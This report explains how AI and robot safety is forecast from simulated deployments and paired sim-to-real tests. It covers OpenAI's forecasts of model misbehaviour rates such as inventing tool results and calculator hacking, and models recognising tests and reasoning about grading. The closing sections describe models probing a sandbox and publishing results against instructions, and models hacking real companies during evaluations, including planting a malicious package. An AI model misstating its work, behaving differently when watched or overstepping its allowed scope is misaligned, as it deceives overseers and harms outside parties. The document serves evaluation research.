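| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
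| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation forecast the new rate of false statements about tools to within 5%, even though that rate more than tripled. The forecast in the last row was 21 times too low. It would have badly misled a developer by suggesting that a problem was disappearing when it had tripled.

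Across all 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the simulation. Reusing the old rates for GPT-5.4 would have given about the same median error, with a worst error of about a factor of 5.

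Williams and colleagues had also preregistered a stricter comparison. It scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of bad replies that later occurred, which gives common misbehaviour more weight. On this score, the simulation did slightly worse overall than the forecast of no change (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). Its gain on tool results almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

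The simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer could perhaps use the old rate unless the simulation forecasts a large change, but the researchers didn't test that rule.

The simulation beat rate forecasts based on Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the history of that result weakens it. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It then corrected an error in its calculations for Challenging Prompts, which improved those forecasts. The researchers therefore don't consider the result confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones made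 before the release, didn't clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and 0.13). Williams and colleagues published every version, including a correction to one of GPT-5.2's rates that made their own method look worse.

### Changed conversations or a changed pipeline?

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running the simulation again after the release, this time on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Let $F$ be the original forecast, $S$ the rate in this second simulation and $R$ the real rate. Then

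$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{R}$$

The same model wrote the replies used to calculate $F$ and $S$ in the same test software, so $F/S$ shows the effect of using different conversations. $S$ and $R$ come from the same model and the same mix of conversations, so apart from chance, $S/R$ measures the effect of the test environment, which is a pipeline mismatch.

The two errors can cancel. If $F$ is 10, $S$ is 20 and $R$ is 10, the forecast looks perfect although each part is wrong by a factor of two. A good forecast for one release is therefore weak evidence that the test environment is right.

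The largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They estimate that in an environment that matched production exactly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The 21-fold error occurred even though the team had the right model, real conversations and access to every detail of the product. Outside evaluators, who have to guess many of these details, could easily do worse.

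The researchers say they have since corrected the software, but they don't report any new ChatGPT forecasts made with it, so the factor of 2.5 is an estimate of what a better simulation could achieve. That estimate also comes from two versions of the same product released within a few months of each other. If a new model came with a new tool, or attracted users with different needs, the mix of conversations could matter much more.

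Choosing more recent conversations may reduce that part of the error. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, and now think the latest weeks might have been a better choice. They can't attribute the weekly variation to users alone, because OpenAI was also changing system prompts and other settings.

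### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only important new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in these four deployments. When they later simulated the GPT-5.1 release, their automated search found it, so the method would have revealed it before the release.

Finding calculator hacking is one success, with a fairly common problem that the team already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of problem occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, but this assumes that the search catches every kind of problem that appears at least ten times in the sample, which one success doesn't establish.

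### Can a model recognise a test?

Replaying real conversations could also help with a problem in most safety tests, which is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would with a real user. To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues showed each complete transcript from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use, a method Needham and colleagues had used in 2025. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for statements that this was a test of its alignment, and for "metagaming", which means any reasoning about oversight or grading.

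| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (school mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

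Every group of traditional tests that they tried, including two not in the table, had a detection rate between 98.9% and 100%. Most of these tests were recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When the detector labelled real conversations as tests, the mistakes were often understandable, because many of these conversations came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with homework.

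On all three measures, the simulation is far closer to real use than the alignment tests are, but explicit statements about testing were less than half as common in the simulation as in production. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that such surprises may be rarer in the simulation. If so, the lower rate is a sign of a mismatch between the simulation and production pipelines.

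### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A detection rate of 99% doesn't show that the model behaved differently in 99% of cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* objects to this kind of measurement because asking a model afterwards whether something was a test doesn't reveal whether it noticed while answering. The table fits this objection, since the detector recognised nearly all the scheming tests but the model called them alignment tests in only about a quarter of its reasoning. Even if a model recognises a mathematics competition, it presumably still gives the answer it believes to be correct.

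To show that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two such experiments from 2025. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed reasoning about being in a test, which changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal signals that correspond to test awareness. This also changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models.

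*Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far a model's own values bias its answers, reports a simpler experiment. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, and bias fell for almost all the models. This shows that a model's belief that it is being tested can change its behaviour, but a plain statement is a much stronger cue than an exam-like format, so an ordinary test could have a smaller effect.

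In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), however, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when open-weight reasoning models mention a test in their reasoning, this has only a limited effect on what they then do. The paper also describes models that were trained on documents about how safety tests work and scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so looking for mentions can miss the problem completely. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results barely correlated, so a model that is good at spotting tests doesn't necessarily change its behaviour when it spots one.

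So we can't correct a traditional test by subtracting a fixed amount for awareness. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples and reasoned about grading in 48%. Apollo couldn't rule out that the model behaves better in such tests than elsewhere. The problem was worse with Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card, which says that Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests but didn't think it could learn much from them because the model mentioned being tested so often.

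Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that a model is being tested, so evaluators don't have to work out how much those cues matter. This works only for behaviour that real conversations provoke. To test whether a model would sabotage its own monitoring, evaluators still have to invent a situation, which the model can more easily recognise as a test.

### Simulating the tools

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation, but a programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls, whose results depend on files, networks and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be too risky, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, as AISI did in its September test of GPT-6 Astra. They used about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with Codex.

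A language model that knows nothing about the original session has to invent what a file contains. The researchers gave it four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated command returns the same result as before;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside access;
- a searchable collection of real tool results from other sessions;
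- read-only access to network services.

The original session also lets the simulator repeat accidents, such as a brief service outage. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based detector the beginning of a session and two possible endings, one real and one simulated. The detector mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulation had no extra help, and in 49.5% when it had all four kinds, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

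A score near 50% shows that this detector couldn't find a difference, but a stronger one might. The detector also judges whether an ending looks real, whereas a safety forecast needs the agent to misbehave as often as it would in production. There is some evidence that it does. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, "just about" within the margin of error according to OpenAI. The simulation then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't give GPT-5.5's later rates, so this forecast remains unchecked, unlike those for ChatGPT.

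Safety testers care most about sessions in which the new model does something the old one never tried, and these are also the sessions for which the simulator has the least information. If GPT-5.4 read a file and stopped, the original session contains nothing about what happens when GPT-5.5 goes on to search for a password.

### Old public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, but anyone can download WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would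 give 50%.

A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), tested five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between failure rates on WildChat conversations and failure rates in production. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to base a release decision on. GPT-5.1 did show calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its production rate, although the models that originally answered those conversations never did it.

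The old conversations are least useful for predicting agents' failures. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents' work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 they give for misalignment as a whole. A few very large errors may account for most of the larger figure, or the two figures may be different kinds of average.

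Outside auditors would also lack access to the product's full set of safeguards and the complete chain of thought, both of which Sheahan and Carroll had. They ran OpenAI's models with those safeguards, so they measured the deployed system rather than the bare model. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This larger increase is to be expected, because whether a model concealed uncertainty depends on what it knew.

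Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This may be because ordinary chats reveal something about how models behave in high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll offer another possible explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty.

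The paper acknowledges that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out favouritism. A judge from another company would be a better check.

### When the grader is wrong

All these rates depend on a grader that makes mistakes, and a few mistakes matter when the rates are this low. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 10 good replies in every 100,000. If the simulation produces 1 truly bad reply per 100,000 and the product produces 10, the forecast is off by a factor of 10. But the grader flags 11 and 20, so the forecast appears to be off by only a factor of 1.8. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide errors that both measurements share.

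Some of the categories also depend on the chain of thought. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the measured rate could fall even if the behaviour stays the same.

### Conversations and failures outside the sample

Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business and API customers, and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out conversations with attached files, so a photo like the one of the painkiller box in the last section would probably not appear. The forecasts apply to the remaining traffic, but people who plan to misuse a model may well prefer temporary chats.

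A random sample also provides little information about rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then weighting the results to correct for this, which helps only if the old conversations include the kind that triggers the failure.

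Each ChatGPT simulation also ends after a single reply. In early experiments, adding more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That result is plausible for ordinary chats but less reassuring for agents that work alone for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then published its results on a public website against instructions. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed such failures, and the company paused access to the model.

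OpenAI then used replay to test a new monitor that follows the whole session, restarting the model in some of the situations where it had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than OpenAI had caught before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. The company had designed the safeguards around these incidents, so the result doesn't show how well they would handle a new kind of failure. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier actions, partly because OpenAI couldn't rebuild every situation exactly.

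No one seems to have independently replicated the ChatGPT forecasts. OpenAI chose the categories, supplied the grader and holds the private conversations needed to check the results. Other developers could repeat the study on their own products. An outside auditor could check OpenAI's own study by taking a copy of the forecasts before a release, comparing them with the results afterward, and having people regrade a sample of the replies.

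## How can an evaluator measure whether a result carries over?

OpenAI could check its forecasts only after a release, by grading real replies. An evaluator with access to both pipelines can measure much of the difference before release, using recorded inputs and a limited number of production runs.

### The claim and the list of stages

The evaluator first writes down the claim that the test should support, such as "In corridors without glass walls, this robot touches a person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters", and the decision that depends on it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) proposes checking whether simulated and physical tests support the same engineering decision, such as choosing between two versions or applying a pass mark. A test can be good enough for one of these decisions but not the other. Suppose version A fails in 2% of simulated runs and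 5% of real ones, and version B fails in 4% and 9%. Version A is better in both settings, so the simulation is good enough for choosing between them. But if the pass mark is a failure rate of at most 3%, A would pass in simulation even though its real failure rate is too high.

Next, the evaluator lists every production stage with its version, settings and hardware, and notes whether the test includes, omits, idealises, models or reimplements it. The list should also include what triggers each stage, so that the evaluator can check whether the test cases trigger it.

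### One recording, two pipelines

The evaluator then feeds the same recorded raw inputs through both pipelines and compares the results after each stage. In this invented example, a robot's lidar has lost two of its last five readings in one direction:

| After this stage | Test pipeline | Production pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Recording (metres) | 0.8, 0.8, none, none, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, none, none, 0.8 |
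| Handling of missing readings | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 3.0, 3.0, 0.8 |
| Averaging | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| Clipping at 3 metres | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| Policy that brakes below 1 metre | Brake | Drive on |

The pipelines first differ in how they handle missing readings. To check whether their averaging code also differs, the evaluator gives both versions the same five numbers from the production column. If both return 1.68, there is no sign that the averaging code differs.

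The comparison should extend to the agent's actions, because a later processing stage or the policy may cancel an earlier difference. It should also include recordings of restarts, dropouts and sudden disturbances, because a filter's delay may not show up in calm recordings.

A test that supplies perfect data has no preprocessing stage to compare with the one in production, so the evaluator needs an independent measurement of the truth. Wong and colleagues, for example, had labelled object positions for their recordings.

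### Restoring the stages

The evaluator restores the bypassed stages one at a time in closed-loop tests to see how a difference develops once the agent's actions affect its inputs, which recordings can't show.

Restoring one stage at a time can miss interactions like those between the disturbances that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined. Suppose a robot collides in 1% of runs when the test bypasses both a filter and a network delay. Restoring either one alone raises the rate to 2%, so each seems to add one percentage point. But restoring both raises it to 9%.

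An evaluator can detect such interactions by testing each stage alone and then testing the full pipeline with one stage removed at a time. With six stages, this takes 14 configurations, including the empty and full pipelines, whereas testing every combination would take 64. This method can still miss an interaction that appears only when, say, three of the six stages are active.

The last comparison uses paired runs. The evaluator runs the same scenario once through each pipeline, with the same starting positions and, if possible, the same random numbers. Exact pairing is difficult with robots. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used the same random seed in both settings. For each real trial, they averaged 20 simulated runs with the object placed at slightly different points in a 2-centimetre square. Averaging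 makes the simulated score more stable, but to compare results on a single scenario, an evaluator still needs a rule for turning the 20 outcomes into one pass or failure.

When a software stage changes, the evaluator can rerun the recordings first. If every output is identical and the timing hasn't changed, the evaluator has little reason to repeat the expensive tests. A new sensor is a bigger problem because the old recordings don't show what it would have measured. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), changing a vehicle's sensor setup makes full-scale field testing of the complete system necessary again.

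### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the new system receives live production inputs and computes actions, but another system or a person stays in control. This tests the real preprocessing, including its timing and faults, without letting the new system cause harm.

The results are easiest to interpret when the two systems choose among a few distinct actions. Suppose they disagree at some point in 0.5% of trips. As in the earlier coupling argument, only those trips can make the two risks differ, so the risks per trip differ by at most half a percentage point, apart from sampling error. This limit is useless for steering angles, which nearly always differ slightly, because almost every trip would then count as a disagreement.

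Shadow operation doesn't show what happens after a disagreement. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that each episode of real driving records only the outcome of the action taken. The researchers used the CARLA simulator so they could rerun the same world with a different action.

Shadow operation can also miss small errors that would build up if the planner were in control. Suppose a planner steers the car 2 centimetres too far left every second. In shadow operation, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the log records only 2-centimetre disagreements. With the planner in control, the car could be 60 centimetres off after half a minute. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the first version of NAVSIM, in which each test starts from what an expert driver's car observed and doesn't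 account for compounding errors.

A language-model agent has the same problem once it chooses a different action from the production agent. If the shadow agent decides to delete a file, the file is still there at the next step, so the evaluator has to stop the comparison or simulate the remaining steps.

### Real hardware in a simulated world

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a simulator sends signals to the product's real computer or sensor unit and reacts to its commands. The Ariane project planned such a test with its real inertial units but dropped it. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts at nine companies that work on automated driving. One expert said that software simulation may be enough for some functions but can't expose hardware failures or delays.

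Testers can also cause faults deliberately. The setup in *FaultGene* (2026) delays the timestamps of sensor data, shifts sensors from their calibrated positions, and flips single bits in the processors' registers. If a frame is delayed longer than the perception software tolerates, the system treats it as lost. Such a test can show how one late frame affects the car's driving, which testing the perception software alone wouldn't reveal.

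The sensor signals are still artificial, though. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how much this matters with a small model car on two indoor tracks. They tested it in four ways:

- entirely in simulation;
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated camera and lidar data;
- with virtual obstacles inserted into the real car's sensor data;
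- with real obstacles and real sensor data.

Using the real car made the movement more realistic but did not fix the problems with simulated sensing. Differences in perception changed the car's behaviour more than differences in movement did. Inserting virtual obstacles into real images came closest to the fully real test.

Even the fully real tests bypassed part of a normal car's pipeline. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers ran the driving software on a workstation in all four settings, and cameras around the track measured the car's position. The study therefore can't show what happens when a slow on-board computer delays the commands or the car miscalculates its position.

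### The lights that were still on

Zhan and colleagues carried out paired testing with smart-home agents, using a camera to check what had physically happened. Their system replayed scenarios from a simulator called SimuHome in a real home running Home Assistant, a program that controls smart devices. In the main light test, a fixed plan sent the commands in place of a live agent. The simulator passed all 240 trials, but the verdict in the home depended on what the researchers checked:

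| What they checked | Failures among the 240 cleared trials |
|---|---|
| The state reported as the command completed | 240 |
| The state reported after a set delay | 20 |
| The light seen by the camera after that delay | 42 |
| The light once it had settled | 0 |

The 42 failures were brief. They occurred only when the command was to switch a light off and the camera checked within a quarter of a second, perhaps because the lamps fade out. The software had sometimes already reported the light as off. The overall failure rate of 17.5% depends on how many trials used very short delays.

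A quarter of a second hardly matters for a lamp, and the researchers chose lights because failures would be harmless. They are concerned about an agent that switches off a heater and relies on the reported state. In a separate test, someone turned on a television without using the software, and the software reported the wrong state for at least about 160 seconds in the two cases they could time clearly. An agent that checked only the software during that time would have acted on false information.

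The researchers also checked that the camera could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one before using its evidence. Some sessions failed this check because of daylight, dusk or drifting exposure, and the researchers excluded them. Without this check, a camera that couldn't see the lamp might have recorded agreement with the simulator.

### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict false clearances. They grouped the earlier trials by the property tested, whether the command was "on" or "off", and the route the command took. If $k$ of $n$ cleared trials in a group had failed, they estimated the group's risk as $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. They fixed these estimates before testing a new route, in which a door sensor switched a lamp.

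Here the verdict being checked came from Home Assistant with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. In all 11 sessions, the profile predicted visible failures better than a baseline that used the route and delay but not whether the command was "on" or "off". The table gives Brier scores (lower is better).

| Forecast | First 3 sessions (36 trials) | Next 8 sessions (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
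| Baseline by route and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Measured delays of each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |

The baseline was easy to beat. In the first three sessions, predicting the overall failure rate for every trial would have scored 0.157, slightly better than the baseline, although nobody knew that rate in advance. A stronger alternative, based on looking up how long each device usually takes, beat the risk profile in seven of the last eight sessions. The researchers controlled the light with curtains in those sessions, and they suggest that their profile may be more useful when conditions change.

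Six of the eight later sessions also had the same pattern of passes and failures, so they provide less evidence than eight independent homes would. Still, the profiles showed that failures measured on some routes can help predict failures on another.

### A second simulator and a second agent

Zhan and colleagues also checked 160 of the light trials with a second simulator. It runs in steps of a tenth of a second, which is too coarse for the 40 trials with the shortest delay. On the other 120, its results always matched the first simulator's, and both missed the same 21 visible failures.

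Requiring both simulators to pass a trial lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only by excluding those 40 trials. The second simulator therefore provided no independent check, much as Ariane's identical backup unit gave no protection. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the related concern that a learned simulator's value as evidence depends partly on its independence from the system it evaluates.

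Pairing is harder when a live agent chooses the actions. One agent followed the expected actions in all 32 physical trials. Another did so in only 23, took different actions in six and took none in three. Excluding unmatched trials makes it easier to compare the simulator with the home, but it could hide the most important cases, where a preprocessing difference changes what the agent does. Zhan and colleagues therefore also calculated results for whatever the agent did.

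The main experiment used only one home and mostly lights. In an office and a second home, the researchers found no false clearances in the reported or settled states. The relays there report a change only after the device confirms it, and the cameras were too slow to detect failures lasting less than a second. The procedure worked in the other two buildings, but the failure rates from the first home don't apply to them.

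### What 60 clean runs prove

Suppose an evaluator takes 60 scenarios that passed the bypassed test, runs them through the production pipeline and sees no failures. If the false clearance risk is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is 4.9%. The upper limit on the risk is therefore 4.9% at the one-sided 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995.

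These figures assume independent runs drawn at random from the scenarios that passed. Sixty runs in the same room on the same afternoon may provide little more evidence than a few.

The evaluator also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose they plan 60 but, after exactly one failure, add 36 more. One failure in 96 runs gives an upper limit just under 4.9%, as does no failures in 60. But if the true risk is 4.9%, adding runs this way raises the probability of wrongly claiming a lower risk from 5% to about 7.5%.

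Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use a method that stays valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. It assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible value of the risk. The gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if it were the true one. If the value is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the evaluator can rule out any value whose gambler reaches 20 dollars.

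A gambler who bets everything on each run passing, at odds that are fair for a 4.9% risk, turns 1 dollar into 20 after 60 passes. That matches the earlier limit, but a single failure would lose all the money. Chen and Weng's method therefore always holds some back. It uses results from several simulators to decide how much to bet, but counts only real outcomes as evidence, so a bad simulator can widen the final range but can't invalidate it. In their experiments, the ranges were on average about 52% narrower than those from the comparison methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real runs.

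### Combining cheap and costly runs

An evaluator often has thousands of simulated runs and a few hundred real ones. The simulated runs can make the estimate of the real failure rate more precise if some scenarios are run both ways. For each run, let $G$ be 1 if it fails in simulation and $F$ be 1 if it fails in deployment, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ extra simulated runs, marked with a prime, and $n$ pairs, the corrected estimate is

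$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - G_i)$$

The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second is the simulator's average error, measured on the pairs. Suppose 2% of 10,000 simulated runs fail. In 200 pairs, 4 scenarios fail in both settings, 6 fail only in deployment, and none fail only in simulation. The average error is 6/200, or 3%, so the corrected failure rate is 5%. Its standard error is

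$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The 200 deployment runs alone also give 5%, but with a standard error of 1.5 points. It would take about 320 deployment runs to match the combined estimate.

The improvement comes from the four shared failures, which cancel out in $F-G$. If the four simulated failures had occurred in different scenarios from the ten real ones, the estimate would still be 5%, but its standard error would be 1.9 points, so the simulations would have made the estimate less precise.

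Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this by multiplying $G$ by a weight that depends on how closely the two settings agree. The best weight is about 0.95 in the first example and close to zero in the second. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $F$ and $G$, the best weight multiplies the variance of the real-runs-only estimate by

$$1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2$$

The formula for $\hat p$ assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from deployment conditions and that the evaluator chooses at random which ones to run both ways. If the evaluator chooses the scenarios that look most dangerous, the correction will probably be too large. The standard error is also unreliable when disagreements are rare. With no disagreements in 200 pairs, the standard error would shrink to 0.14 percentage points, although the true disagreement rate could still be 1.5%.

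### What robot and car tests gained

In one test, Luo and colleagues estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle by combining 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated version of each, and 781 extra simulations. This reduced the estimate's variance by 82.9% compared with using the 138 real drives alone. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have required 807 real drives. Simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995, probably in part because the simulator had reconstructed those drives from their own recordings.

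For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one reduced the variance by about 6%. The paper says that matching this reduction with real tests alone would have taken 38% more of them. That figure seems to leave out the runs used to train the model, and the published variances suggest that about 6% more real tests would have been enough.

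Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired tests, real and simulated, of a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. Adding simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25%. But when they left out one difficult starting position, the correlation between simulated and real results fell from 0.59 to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer helped. The simulations apparently predicted that the difficult position would be harder than the easy ones, but not which objects would cause trouble in the easy positions. The extra simulated objects also came from a different collection than the real ones, so the statistical guarantee depends on how well the two collections match.

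Two 2026 papers develop these methods further. *Beyond Binary Success* combines real and simulated tests of robot arms, and *X4Val* trains a neural network to predict the real result.

A combined estimate of the failure rate adds little information about false clearance. In the invented example, 6 of the 196 paired scenarios that passed in simulation failed in deployment, so the estimated risk of false clearance is 3.1%, but it could be as high as about 6%. The 10,000 extra simulations hardly reduce that uncertainty, because nobody knows which of their passes would have failed in deployment. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages, not the risk of rare, severe outcomes.

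### When leaving stages out is the better test

Bypassing part of the pipeline is sometimes a better way to find a fault than testing the whole thing. If a car brakes too late, a tester can give its planner the true position of the obstacle. If the car still brakes late, the planner or the brakes are at fault, and improving the detector alone won't fix the problem. If it now brakes in time, the tester can restore the detector and tracker separately. Song and colleagues' interviewees said that early, simplified tests make faults easier to isolate and let testers run huge numbers of scenarios.

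Bypassing preprocessing also lets an evaluator test rare states. Suppose a detector loses a nearby cyclist for a full second only once in 100,000 encounters. The evaluator would need 100,000 encounters on average to see how the planner responds, but can see it immediately by deleting the cyclist from the object list. This test estimates what happens after the loss, but the evaluator has to measure separately how often the loss occurs.

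A failure found by skipping preprocessing might depend on an input that the production pipeline can't produce. To check, the tester can look for a raw input that causes the same failure through the full pipeline, such as a real camera scene in which the detector loses the cyclist. Finding one confirms the danger, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exists.

### When the test reaches the real world

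Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models had to find secret information on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

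In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026.

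In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

These models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic says these safeguards would have blocked the attacks, but it doesn't describe a test of that claim. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reports that the models "broke out" of the test environment. Anthropic says the models didn't deliberately try to escape and used a connection that was already open.

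The incidents also show a risk of making tests realistic so that models won't recognise them. A model used to lifelike exercises may mistake a real company for part of one. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have used the internet if its prompt had specified which systems were in scope. But an evaluator can't rely on a model to follow instructions when the test is meant to find out how it behaves.

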